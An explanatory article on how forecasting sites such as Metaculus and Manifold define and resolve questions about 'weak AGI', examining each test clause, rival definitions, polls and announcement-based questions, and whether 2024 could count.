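# "Weak AGI" in forecasting questions, and whether reaching it in 2024 would have changed daily life

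## What "weak AGI" means and why 2024 was a candidate year

Weak AGI, or weakly general AI, is a forecasters' term for an AI system with broad abilities that still falls short of full artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means an AI system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. There is no agreed test for it, and definitions differ a good deal in how much they require. A report on AGI timelines from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy defines it strictly, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Definitions of weak AGI require less than full AGI, but they also differ in how much less.

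The best-known definition of weak AGI comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and are scored for accuracy. Since January 2020, its users have been estimating when one system will be able to hold a convincing conversation, solve pronoun puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The press has given this rather odd mix of skills grander names. For example, The Decoder's 2023 news report on the question was titled *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. A reader of that headline could reasonably expect daily life to be different after that date. 2024 is a useful year for checking that expectation, because weak AGI already existed by then under some definitions but not others.

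### Three phrases that sound alike

"Weak AI" has a meaning in philosophy that has little to do with forecasting. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used the term for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind because they help us state and test hypotheses more precisely. He used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Searle rejected strong AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, his argument rests on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules for handling symbols) does not suffice for semantics (meaning).

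That dispute does not depend on how well the machine performs. Searle could deny that a program had a mind even if it outscored every human on every exam, so his view is compatible with a very capable AGI.

Many people also use "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI, meaning a system that does one kind of job, such as playing chess, however well it does it. The standard examples in 2020 were image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

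"Weakly general AI" belongs on this scale from narrow to general and is unrelated to Searle's distinction. A weakly general system must be general, but only enough to pass a particular list of tests. The definition excludes single-purpose systems, so "weak AGI" does not mean "weak AI" in the single-purpose sense.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

A Metaculus question comes with a background text and resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when and how the question can be answered. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract. The background is only an aid, and the criteria take precedence if the two conflict. The site's administrators enter the final answer. If they cannot establish what happened, they resolve the question as "ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, they annul it. Nobody receives a score in either case, so forecasters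 have good reason to read the criteria closely and give less weight to the title.

On a question about timing, each forecaster spreads probabilities over possible dates. The site combines these into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Because the median is the middle value, one eccentric forecaster cannot move it very far. If three people put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, their unweighted median is 60%, and it stays at 60% if the lowest forecast drops to 1%.

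For dates, Metaculus also shows the 25th and 75th percentiles. The span between them is the middle-half range. Forecasters collectively see a 50% chance that the date falls inside it and a 25% chance that it falls on each side. These ranges can be very wide, so a headline that gives only the median leaves out most of the forecast. Metaculus' second, harder question about AGI, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median of July 2032 and a middle-half range of November 2027 to December 2041 when 1,741 people had forecast on it. Forecasters also gave a 1.4% chance that the date would come after 2199.

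Metaculus reports in *Less Noise, More Truth* that events its community rates at 70% happen roughly 70% of the time. Its record on AI looked worse in 2023. Under Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), a post on a forum for effective altruists, a commenter named Vasco Grilo listed the site's Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A year before resolution, the community prediction had scored 0.145 over 334 questions of all kinds, but 0.254 over the 13 questions about AI. Thirteen questions is a tiny sample, so I would not conclude that the forecasts are worthless, but the AI score makes it hard to treat a median date for AGI as precise.

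Manifold is a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome using mana, a play currency that can't be converted into cash. According to Manifold, a correct share pays one mana when the market resolves and a wrong one pays nothing, so traders can read the price as a probability. If "yes" shares cost 0.29 mana and a trader believes the chance is 40%, each share is worth 0.40 mana to her on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Metaculus users state their probabilities without staking anything.

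The two sites also differ in who decides the answer. On Manifold, the market's creator resolves it and may use personal judgement, and moderators overturn the result only in exceptional cases. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% at one point during trading. Its creator linked to the Metaculus question but also required industry experts to agree, in retrospect, that the milestone had been reached. One trader bet on "no" because of the video-game test and the requirement for a single unified system. Another commenter objected to the expert-agreement rule, arguing that industry experts are biased. The 29% therefore reflected traders' guesses about both AI progress and how the creator would interpret the experts' views.

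### How the question lost the name "AGI"

A Metaculus user called Anthony (2020) opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020, under the original title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Anthony acknowledged that AGI is hard to define precisely and mentioned a separate question about human-machine parity in an adversarial test, in which judges try to expose the machine. The new question was meant to use a definition closer to established benchmarks, with "an arguably somewhat lower bar".

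A year later, *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, still described the question as a forecast of the "first AGI". It added that the task was easier than reaching full human-level intelligence, but that a system would need some impressive general ability to succeed in such different domains.

The question's wording had changed by March 2023. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the newer version under another organisation's name. The definition uses "AI system" instead of "artificial general intelligence", the headline question is about a "weakly general AI system", and the sentence about a lower bar is gone. The wording of the four tests is unchanged.

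Metaculus most likely renamed the question because people would confuse it with a much harder one that had nearly the same title. Metaculus opened the harder question in August 2020, and its web address still contains the phrase "first artificial general intelligence system". The tests in the renamed question did not change, so forecasts from before and after the renaming are comparable. But an article from 2020 or 2021 that cites the renamed question for the arrival of "AGI" is about what Metaculus now calls weakly general AI.

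### Why people spoke of 2024

The year 2024 fell between claims that a form of AGI already existed and the dates forecast for weak AGI. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023, Microsoft researchers wrote of "sparks" of AGI, and Matuschak, in his published notes, called the model "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". Metaculus forecasters applied stricter tests. Leong found that they expected weak AGI in a little over two years, and a few months later The Decoder reported a median forecast of January 2026.

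The disagreement was largely about what "weak AGI" meant. Matuschak's reason was that GPT-4 did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task, though he acknowledged that Metaculus had stronger criteria. Under Leong's post, one commenter asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when GPT-4 had surely passed that level. Another, Erich Grunewald, replied that the forecast was about a specific list of criteria and that the label didn't matter. Both positions are coherent, and someone who holds the looser one can date weak AGI to 2023 or 2024 without disputing any test results.

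### What would count as a visible change

David Mathers wrote in the same discussion that the Metaculus definitions do not require anything transformative, such as automating all labour or scientific research. He described them as sets of technical benchmarks that are not very important in themselves, but that people presume go along with the changes they do care about. Whether that presumption is right is the most important issue for daily life. Testing it requires a way to measure change, and there are two good candidates.

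One is daily routine, including whether people use AI, how often, for which tasks, and what they have stopped doing as a result. Surveys and usage logs can measure this, at least roughly. The other is economic aggregates, such as the number of jobs, wages, prices and output growth, which statistical agencies publish regardless of interest in AI.

Daily routines can change without affecting economic aggregates, and aggregates can change without affecting most people's routines. If half of all office workers drafted their emails with a chatbot and spent the ten minutes they saved on a longer lunch, their routine would change but measured output would not. If a few large insurers automated claims handling, employment in that occupation would drop, while almost everyone else's day would stay the same. Aggregates are also hard to interpret because wages and prices move every year for reasons unrelated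 to AI. A rise or fall after an AI milestone is little evidence of the milestone's effect until someone has estimated what would have happened without it.

It also matters whether the change is supposed to come from a system gaining an ability, from someone declaring a milestone, or from people adopting the system. A system can gain an ability inside a laboratory without anyone outside knowing. A developer, a journalist or a forecasting site can declare a milestone early, late or wrongly. Metaculus, which hosts Anthony's question, has a related one about declarations alone, which asked whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI. In late October of that year, forecasters gave it a 1% chance. People can also start using a system and rearrange their work or habits around it without any milestone being reached. One commenter on Leong's post predicted in 2023 that there would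 be no AGI for at least ten years, but that people would keep using AI a lot for the things it does well.

The Metaculus question can resolve through a demonstration or through a confident, credible statement by a system's developers. If people dispute the case, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote takes place much later. For example, if a laboratory trains a system in January, publishes a paper on it in June, and the panel rules in its favour two years later, the official date is June of the first year. A panel could therefore still place weak AGI in 2024 if it found that a system publicly described that year had met all the criteria. That decision would not change people's routines, wages or output in 2024.

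## The Metaculus definition, clause by clause

The four tests in the Metaculus question are a Turing test, a set of pronoun puzzles, the mathematics section of the SAT (an exam many American students take when applying to university) and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. One system has to pass all four, so the official date for weak AGI depends on whichever test is passed last.

According to Metaculus, a typical college-educated human could easily complete all four tests. This seems optimistic, since only about a quarter of students beat the score required on the mathematics test. But the remark is not a condition, so it doesn't affect how the question resolves. The text doesn't give a reason for choosing each test. It only describes the general goal of AI research, a machine with the same general-purpose reasoning and problem-solving abilities as people.

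### A Turing test of the Loebner type

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Metaculus clause requires a system that can "reliably" pass a test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".

The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the 2018 final, which had four judges, four chatbots, four humans and four rounds. In each round, a judge had 25 minutes to question one chatbot and one human by instant message. A chatbot needed to fool half the judges to win silver. The strongest entrant that year, Mitsuku, won bronze but was far from winning silver.

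Judges could ask about anything, and a correct answer could count against a chatbot. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, gave the example of a judge who asks for the population of Norway. Most people would say they had no idea, so an exact figure would reveal the machine. The test therefore measures how well a system imitates a person, as well as how much it knows. Anthony presumably chose it to represent open-ended conversation, which draws on common knowledge of almost any subject. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* rates it the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak spot can keep asking about it.

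The silver-medal rule fits awkwardly with the word "reliably". If a chatbot is so humanlike that the judges can only guess, each judge has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly, and the chance that at least two out of four do so is 11/16, or about 69%. A perfect imitation of a human would miss the silver medal in nearly a third of contests. A chatbot that each judge mistakes for the human only 30% of the time would still win silver in about 35% of contests. One contest is therefore weak evidence either way. Reliability would have to mean something like a success rate over many contests, but the question doesn't set a rate or a number of contests.

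It also isn't obvious which Loebner rules apply. For the first contest, in 1991, the organisers used a newspaper advertisement to recruit ten judges with no special expertise in computer science. The last contest, in 2019, had no judges. The words "of the type" mean that Anthony's question can still be used now that the prize has ended. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which was tied to the real medal, resolved as ambiguous. Another question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026*, closed with a community prediction of 60% and was then left awaiting resolution.

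Metaculus' administrators interpret the silver criteria in this clause as meaning "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", as opposed to one with judges who know little or nothing about the domain. They based this on earlier Loebner contests, in which judges had asked chatbots Winograd schema questions, the pronoun puzzles described below. The inference is reasonable, though the 1991 Loebner contest used lay judges.

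This interpretation makes the test much harder, because an informed judge knows where chatbots tend to fail. In the LessWrong discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one commenter thought the silver prize was out of reach because GPT-4 played most board games badly, and a judge can test that by text. A judge could also ask for something that commercial chatbots refuse to do. Someone who has never thought about chatbots is more likely to spend five minutes asking about hobbies and the weather.

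### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve using common knowledge. In the invented example "Maya couldn't hear the radio over the kettle because it was too loud," "it" refers to the kettle. If "loud" is changed to "quiet", "it" refers to the radio. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know that loud sounds drown out quiet ones.

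Anthony's criteria require a score of 90% or more on a "robust version" of this challenge. The test can be WinoGrande, a large collection of such problems, or a comparable set on which people also score at least 90%. Robustness matters because a program can sometimes get the right answer without understanding the situation. If "loud" appears near "kettle" more often than near "radio" in ordinary writing, a program that only counts how often words appear near each other will choose correctly. WinoGrande's builders tried to filter out items with such giveaways.

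Each item has two possible answers, so random guessing scores 50%. A system that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will average 90%. The threshold is therefore a little less demanding than it looks, but still far above chance. The test most likely measures common sense, or at least the part people need to follow an ordinary sentence.

This clause leaves less room for argument than the others because the test has a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and anyone with access to the model can run it. Its main weakness is that the questions and answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training, which the criteria don't restrict.

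### The SAT mathematics section and its missing clause

For the mathematics test, the system must take the full mathematics section of a standard SAT from roughly 2015 to 2020, using only images of the exam pages. It must score at the 75th percentile of that year's human students, which Metaculus gives as 600 for 2016, on a scale from 200 to 800.

In another invented example, a page shows a straight line on a grid, passing through (2, 7) and (6, 15), and asks where the line crosses the vertical axis. The line rises 8 units over 4, so its slope is 2, and going back 2 units from the first point gives a height of 3. The arithmetic is easy, but the system has to read the points off the picture first. The leading language models of January 2020 accepted only text, so the image requirement ruled them out however good their algebra was. The test seems to stand for quantitative reasoning combined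 with the ability to use a page as a student would see it.

The 2020 text also required a system to have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Developers could train it on other mathematics problems, as long as these were "arguably distinct" from SAT exams. This limit rules out systems trained on every past paper, so a pass is some evidence that the system can apply mathematics it learned elsewhere to an exam it has barely seen.

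A later version of the criteria ends after the requirement about images and omits the limit on practice exams. The limit was still there in late March 2023, when Erich Grunewald quoted it in the comments under Leong's post. Forum users still treated it as binding after Google began releasing its Gemini models in December 2023, so it was probably removed after that. The later criteria don't give a date or reason.

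The most likely reason is that nobody could check the limit, and that leading models almost certainly broke it. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of web text, where practice exams are easy to find, and they rarely list what they used. They also have no commercial reason to remove SAT exams for a forecasting question. Testing a model on an exam written after its training data ends would normally solve the problem, but the criteria specify an exam from about 2015 to 2020, and any model trained in 2023 or later could have seen every exam from those years.

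There is still a good argument against deleting the limit. A forecaster who read the original criteria closely could have chosen a late date because no laboratory was likely to respect the limit. Removing it while the question was open made that forecast worse through no fault of the forecaster. The limit also had a purpose, since a system that needs thousands of practice questions to reach 600 is arguably less general than one that needs a handful. The later wording treats the two alike, so the median dates from before and after the change are forecasts for slightly different questions.

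### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground maze full of traps, ladders and locked doors. In the opening room, the player has to climb down, get past a rolling skull, pick up a key and carry it back to a door. The game gives no points until the player reaches the key, so a program that learns by pressing buttons and watching its score has almost nothing to learn from.

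Anthony's criteria require a system to learn the game and explore all 24 rooms, using only visual input and the standard controls, so it cannot read the positions of objects from the game's memory. It must do this in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The word "equivalent" appears to cover programs that play at high speed or in several copies at once. For example, ten copies that each play for nine hours would use 90 hours of the allowance.

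The game was already a well-known benchmark in AI research. The criteria refer forecasters to a related question, and Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge* (2017) was open for forecasts from July 2017 to August 2018. The test is probably a proxy for the ability to learn an unfamiliar task quickly and plan towards a distant reward. It is the only one of the four tests in which the system has to act and deal with the consequences.

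The criteria don't specify whether the system has to reach all 24 rooms in one game or can visit them over many attempts. They limit hours of play but not reading, so a language model trained on written walkthroughs seems to start with its full allowance of playing time. The word "explore" suggests that the system doesn't have to finish the level.

Some people would rather judge this test by its purpose. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an informal trial of Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in early 2025 to control a web browser. The tester built a simple platform game, meant to be about as complex as the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and adapted it to Operator's poor vision. Operator reached the goal after about ten minutes of attempts and four hints. The tester concluded that it met the Atari requirement "per its original intention".

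I̶t is hard to accept that conclusion.

The trial used a different and much simpler game than the one named in the clause, and the tester himself found that the visual and motor demands of the named game were far beyond Operator. Learning from the screen is a large part of what the clause requires. The same post also lists a two-hour Turing test as a condition of Anthony's question, but that condition belongs to Metaculus' harder question about general AI.

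### One unified system

All four results must come from "a single unified software system". Metaculus says the system should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. This excludes a package in which a chatbot passes the game to one specialised program and the exam to another. Metaculus adds that the requirement isn't really meant as a test of introspection, so the explanations don't seem to have to describe accurately how the system reached its answers.

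The clause matters whenever people add up results from different models. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reported that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, all but the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, so his list doesn't show that any single model passed all three. A newer model may well be able to, because it can usually do what its predecessors did, but someone still has to run all the tests on the same model.

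A more serious objection is that a system could satisfy the clause without being general. A developer could fine-tune (further train) one neural network on pronoun puzzles, SAT problems, Montezuma's Revenge and humanlike chat. The same network would handle all four, with no separate game-playing part, and could also talk about what it was doing. Yet it might be no better than before at any other task, and possibly worse, since fine-tuning on one kind of task can damage performance on others. Apart from the old limit on SAT exams, the criteria don't forbid training for the tests.

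Defenders of the definition can reply that Metaculus describes the aim as a single system "applicable to many problems", and that four such different tests are hard to pass without broad ability. The stated aim is weak support, because the criteria don't include any problems beyond the four. The point about different tests depends on how strict the Turing test is. If informed judges can ask about anything for 25 minutes, a developer can't prepare the system for a short list of topics, and a narrow system will probably get caught. The objection succeeds if the judges are casual and the conversations short. Even a strict Turing test covers only what a judge can examine by text, so it wouldn't show whether the system could learn a second video game.

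The clause is also hard to apply to modern AI products, because many of them run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it memory, tools or a way to act. A model that keeps written notes while it plays is still plausibly one system, but a model that calls a separate program trained only on Montezuma's Revenge looks more like the patchwork that the clause excludes. Many designs fall in between, and the criteria don't specify which of these count as one system.

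### Who decides, and which date counts

Metaculus accepts a credible statement from the developers in place of a demonstration, so nobody has to run the four tests in public. A statement was probably the only workable evidence for the original limit on SAT exams in the training data, because outsiders cannot inspect that data. But the statement has to concern these criteria. A chief executive's announcement that the company has built AGI would not be enough, because it doesn't establish that the developers claim specific results, such as exploring 24 rooms in under 100 hours.

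The panel settles disputes by majority vote, so Anthony needs only one of his two chosen experts to agree with him. The criteria call for him to choose them "in good faith", but don't define an expert. They also give the panel no instructions about unclear wording, such as a requirement to follow the administrators' reading of the Turing clause.

The first public description of the system "and its capabilities" sets the official date. This wording is ambiguous when someone discovers a relevant capability after the model's release. Suppose a company releases a model in 2024 with a report on its conversation and mathematics, and in 2026 an outside researcher finds that the same model can learn Montezuma's Revenge. The date is in 2024 if a general description of the model is enough, but in 2026 if the description has to cover all the relevant capabilities.

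### The same system under two readings

An invented case shows how much can depend on one clause. A laboratory publishes a model in June 2024, with a full report on its abilities. The model scores 93% on WinoGrande. Its training data contained five SAT exams, and it scores 710 on an SAT mathematics section from photographs of the pages. It explores all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after 80 hours of play, and it can discuss what it is doing throughout.

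The laboratory also runs two sets of Turing tests. Members of the public who chat for five minutes mistake the model for the human 60% of the time, while experienced judges given 25 minutes do so 15% of the time.

If a Loebner-type test means any conversation test in which the machine fools at least half the judges, the model passes and weak AGI dates from June 2024. On the administrators' reading, the relevant figure is 15%. At that rate, the model would fool at least two of four judges in only about 11% of contests, which is too few to count as reliable, so the model fails and the question stays open.

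Traders had much the same argument about a real system in the comments on Manifold's *AGI When*, a market about a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Judges in one trial had taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but some traders objected that the conversations lasted only five minutes.

The SAT clause can also reverse the result. If the invented model had trained on thirty SAT exams instead of five, then even with the most lenient Turing test it would fail under the 2020 criteria, though it would pass under the later criteria with the same test.

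## Other definitions used in forecasting questions

Anthony's question uses four tests to decide when weak AGI arrived. Other forecasting questions use a harder list of tests, expert opinion, a vote among a website's users, one person's everyday tasks, or a company's own announcement. Their titles are often nearly identical, but one question can resolve "yes" years before another. Some have a recorded answer for 2024, which Anthony's question doesn't.

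### Harder lists of tests

Metaculus opened its general-AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), seven months after Anthony's. It keeps the requirement for a single unified system and much the same rules for resolution, but replaces the four tests. According to the copy of the criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must:

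- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions that favour the humans;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, by controlling suitable robotic hardware and following instructions that a person could read;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a set of questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many academic fields;
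- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with the first program it writes for each.

Metaculus says only that "at least some humans" can complete each test, whereas it describes Anthony's tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. The exam is also harder because it sets a minimum score for each subject, so a system that averages 98% but gets 74% in accounting would fail.

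The Turing test requirement has a loophole, because one well-designed test is enough evidence that a system passes "reliably". If a system had a 10% chance of passing such a test and ten laboratories each ran one, there would be a 65% chance that at least one recorded a pass. Metaculus' administrators decide whether a test was well designed, but the criteria don't require them to count the failures.

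The Ferrari test is the only one in either Metaculus question that involves the physical world. A system that could do every office job but couldn't assemble a model car would fail, so the official date could come long after office workers had noticed a change. But assembling one model is a narrow skill, and a developer could train a system for it. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is meant to resolve on its creator's judgment of whether the winning system deserves to be called AGI, based on whether anything fundamental prevents it from, for example, running a company or developing medicines. Only seven traders took part, and they put the chance that the Metaculus question is too weak at 76%.

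Matthew Barnett wrote another Metaculus question that tests only conversation. Its Turing test lasts at least two consecutive hours, and all the judges and human participants must be experts on current AI and how it fails. The test is adversarial, and the human participants try to prove that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

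This pass mark is more lenient than it looks. With five human participants, 20% is one person, so a judge's rating counts in the machine's favour unless the judge ranks the machine as the least human of the six. A judge guessing at random would rank it last one time in six. The machine can pass even if judges rank it last half the time, which is three times the rate expected by chance.

Traders debated this kind of test in early 2025, in the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*. One objected that many humans would fail if the examiners suspected them of being machines. Barnett's scoring largely addresses this, because humans who do badly make the test easier for the machine to pass. Two other objections are harder to answer. Large laboratories try to stop their models from deceiving people, so a test of deception could give a date a year or two late. The date also depends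 on when somebody organises a two-hour session with a room full of experts. A trader called dreev still defended the test, arguing that nothing short of true AGI was likely to pass it.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest with 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier contests) and 89 experts, combined the two Metaculus lists. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the tournament's organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, a system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across diverse fields, solve APPS problems, and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. These are roughly the requirements of the general-AI question with the video game in place of the model car, so a system without a body could pass. The forecasting group Samotsvety used a harder variant, in which the machine competes in a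 Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts.

### Expert opinion

Experts can judge a system even if nobody has run a particular test on it. Victor Li, who created the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025, told traders that he would resolve it "yes" if he believed a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He didn't name any experts, but he admitted that "the majority of industry experts" was a vague measure and planned to use common sense.

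Li linked to Anthony's question, but Li's rule made the four tests little more than a guide. One trader asked what would happen if experts agreed that weak AGI existed but no system had beaten Montezuma's Revenge. Under the rule, it seems the question would resolve "yes". The rule also avoids the old limit on SAT exams in the training data.

Li, who would settle the market, bet on "no". He more or less expected the AI of 2025 to be weak AGI, but he doubted that industry experts would recognise it. The commenter who distrusted industry experts had the opposite worry, and compared asking them to asking a car salesman how good the car is.

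Manifold's *Will AI be officially recognized as 'AGI'* requires both an announcement by a major laboratory and a general consensus among independent experts. Requiring consensus would prevent a laboratory's marketing claim from being enough on its own. It would probably also delay a "yes", since independent experts disagree about what AGI means.

In the Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed. Finding out what one person thinks is much easier than establishing what most experts think, but the answer then depends on his standards.

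Some of the same forecasters answered a later survey with a much more demanding definition, under which AGI would have arrived if cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or if AI brought about a comparably profound transformation. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave this a median chance of 13% by 2070, although those who took both surveys had given Bostrom's affirmation a 21% chance by 2050. Twenty extra years should have raised the probability, so the definition probably made a large difference. The comparison is imperfect because the later survey offered no reward for accuracy and 78 superforecasters answered it, compared with about 30 for the Bostrom question.

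Under the survey's definition, AGI could cheaply replace all human labour, so daily life would have to change. The definition is no use for finding out whether AGI changes daily life, because the change is part of what AGI means.

### Written descriptions and remote jobs

Many markets describe AGI in ordinary language. In Manifold's series on whether AGI will arrive before a given year, the creator described AGI as a system that can, in theory, perform any intellectual task a human can, and mentioned abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience. The markets for "before 2024" and "before 2025" both resolved "no".

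A loose description works well while nearly everyone agrees that AI falls short of it, but as AI gets closer, people have to decide what the words mean. The creator had deleted their account by early 2025, which left traders to argue about the phrase "learn quickly, and learn from experience". A strict reading would require a system to keep retraining itself, while a lenient one would accept extensive note-taking, as Anthropic's Claude model did while playing Pokémon. Some traders wanted to replace the description with a Turing test, and others wanted to cancel the markets. One defender of the description thought its three sentences were more useful than three pages of Metaculus criteria.

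Dreev suggested comparing AI with a remote worker who can join video calls, send emails, write code and use any website. Under this definition, a system counts as AGI if it does all of this at least as well as humans. A critic replied that such a system could get work done without learning quickly, so it might not satisfy the original wording. Another trader wanted the definition to require doing a whole job, including planning and setting priorities, because a system might manage every separate task and still do the job poorly.

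Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* requires a system to match human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Fixing the year is sensible, because otherwise jobs that AI had already taken over might disappear from the list, and the standard would keep changing. A definition based on jobs is also far more relevant to the economy than one based on pronoun puzzles. But it would be very expensive to test, since a fair trial of even one job could take months. As a shortcut, the creator lets a widespread consensus among AI researchers override the criteria.

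Definitions based on remote work leave out physical jobs. People also disagree about whether intelligence itself requires a body, as in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous. Those who think it doesn't require one argue that we would consider an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. A critic replied that the real concern is whether a system can receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. The practical limitation matters more for daily life, because a system that can only work remotely can't lift a patient or repair a roof, whether or not it is intelligent.

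### Polls that leave AGI undefined

Some forecasters leave AGI undefined and ask people whether it exists. In a monthly poll, Manifold users decided for themselves what "artificial general intelligence" meant. The only guidance was that a "weak" system didn't need to manipulate the physical world. About a third of respondents in 2024 believed that weak AGI already existed, and the trend suggested that a majority would by February 2025.

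This is good evidence that people who follow AI disagreed about whether 2024 counted. The projection is weaker evidence. Responses can shift because a new model comes out, respondents adopt a different meaning of AGI, or different people answer that month, and a trend line can't separate these causes.

The same series was due to add a poll on "weak superintelligence" in September 2024, and traders could bet on whether majorities would recognise AGI and weak superintelligence within six months of each other. The rules covered the possibility that a majority would recognise superintelligence first. That would contradict the ordinary meanings of the terms, but it could happen because the polls left them undefined.

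In Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, users vote at the start of each year on whether AGI existed in the previous one. The creator wanted to see which definition people would converge on, rather than prescribe one. In April 2026, the market gave 2024 a 3% chance of being the first year to get a majority of yes votes, though only six people had traded.

Another poll, Manifold's *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human"*, was about whether "AGI" of that level existed at the end of 2025. It was based on a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within two or three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked to it for an hour. Amodei was describing only the impression a model makes in conversation, so the word "AGI" made the claim considerably stronger. One trader pointed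 out that answering questions well is different from being as competent as a typical desk worker.

In February 2025, traders gave this poll a 57% chance of a "yes". Some were betting on how people would vote as much as on the technology. One bought "no" shares because they expected too few people to admit that AGI had arrived. Another had predicted in 2024 that the AI of late 2025 would count as AGI by people's 2024 standards, but that by late 2025 people would say it wasn't *true* AGI. If standards keep rising like this, a poll may never reach a "yes" majority, however much AI improves. Publicity could instead push a poll toward "yes", since respondents don't have to check test results before they vote.

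### One person's list of tasks

Jacob Pfau avoided both problems by asking when AI would be useful to him. Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* lists ten tasks, and an individual AI had to do more than five of them without much effort on his part:

1. write code with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, with at least 75% of it ready to use;
2. improve his writing by anticipating criticism and suggesting clarifications;
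3. turn bullet points into blog-style text, successfully half the time;
4. answer questions as well as a PhD-student teaching assistant, and write useful flashcards;
5. give more useful therapy consultations than his current therapist;
6. turn economics and philosophy papers into podcasts;
7. review research more usefully than PhD students typically do;
8. recommend books, and suggest activities that he then takes up;
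9. become his first choice for brainstorming and debate;
10. write complete short stories that he would willingly read to the end.

Pfau resolved the market in November as "no" for before 2025 and "yes" for before 2026. He had earlier found GPT-4 useful only for code and therapy, and even there it didn't meet his standard. In 2025 he guessed that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would already be good enough.

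In his final explanation, he said he had used AI for music recommendations, creative writing and changes to his physiotherapist's exercise routine. He liked its help with turning bullet points into text, and he suspected that a new reviewing service based on a GPT model often did better than a random student from the same department. That covers four of the ten tasks. He described the others as "variously fulfilled", except that podcasts probably weren't good enough and writing improvement was borderline. The reviewing service may have been a different system from the one he used for the rest, although the rules called for an individual AI. His "yes" therefore seems to rest more on his overall impression than on a strict count.

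Pfau had warned traders that he would be flexible about the details, and he limited his own stake to less than 50 mana. Publicity alone could hardly satisfy his definition, because he had to find the system useful himself. His result also gives one concrete example of crossing an AGI threshold, with visible effects that included new music and a better exercise routine. A nurse or a bus driver would have listed very different effects, so his result is only evidence about people with similar work and interests.

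### Announcements

Questions about announcements are the easiest to settle because nobody has to judge the AI. The Metaculus user RyanBeck (2024) wrote the question on laboratories' claims in 2025. A copy in a tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, resolved "no". So did Metaculus' question on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that it was AGI.

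Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* requires a company to announce explicitly that it has achieved or developed AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* was looser and counted actions that OpenAI would otherwise reserve for having achieved AGI. That makes it harder for a company to avoid the question through careful wording, but the question's creator has to decide what counts as a hint.

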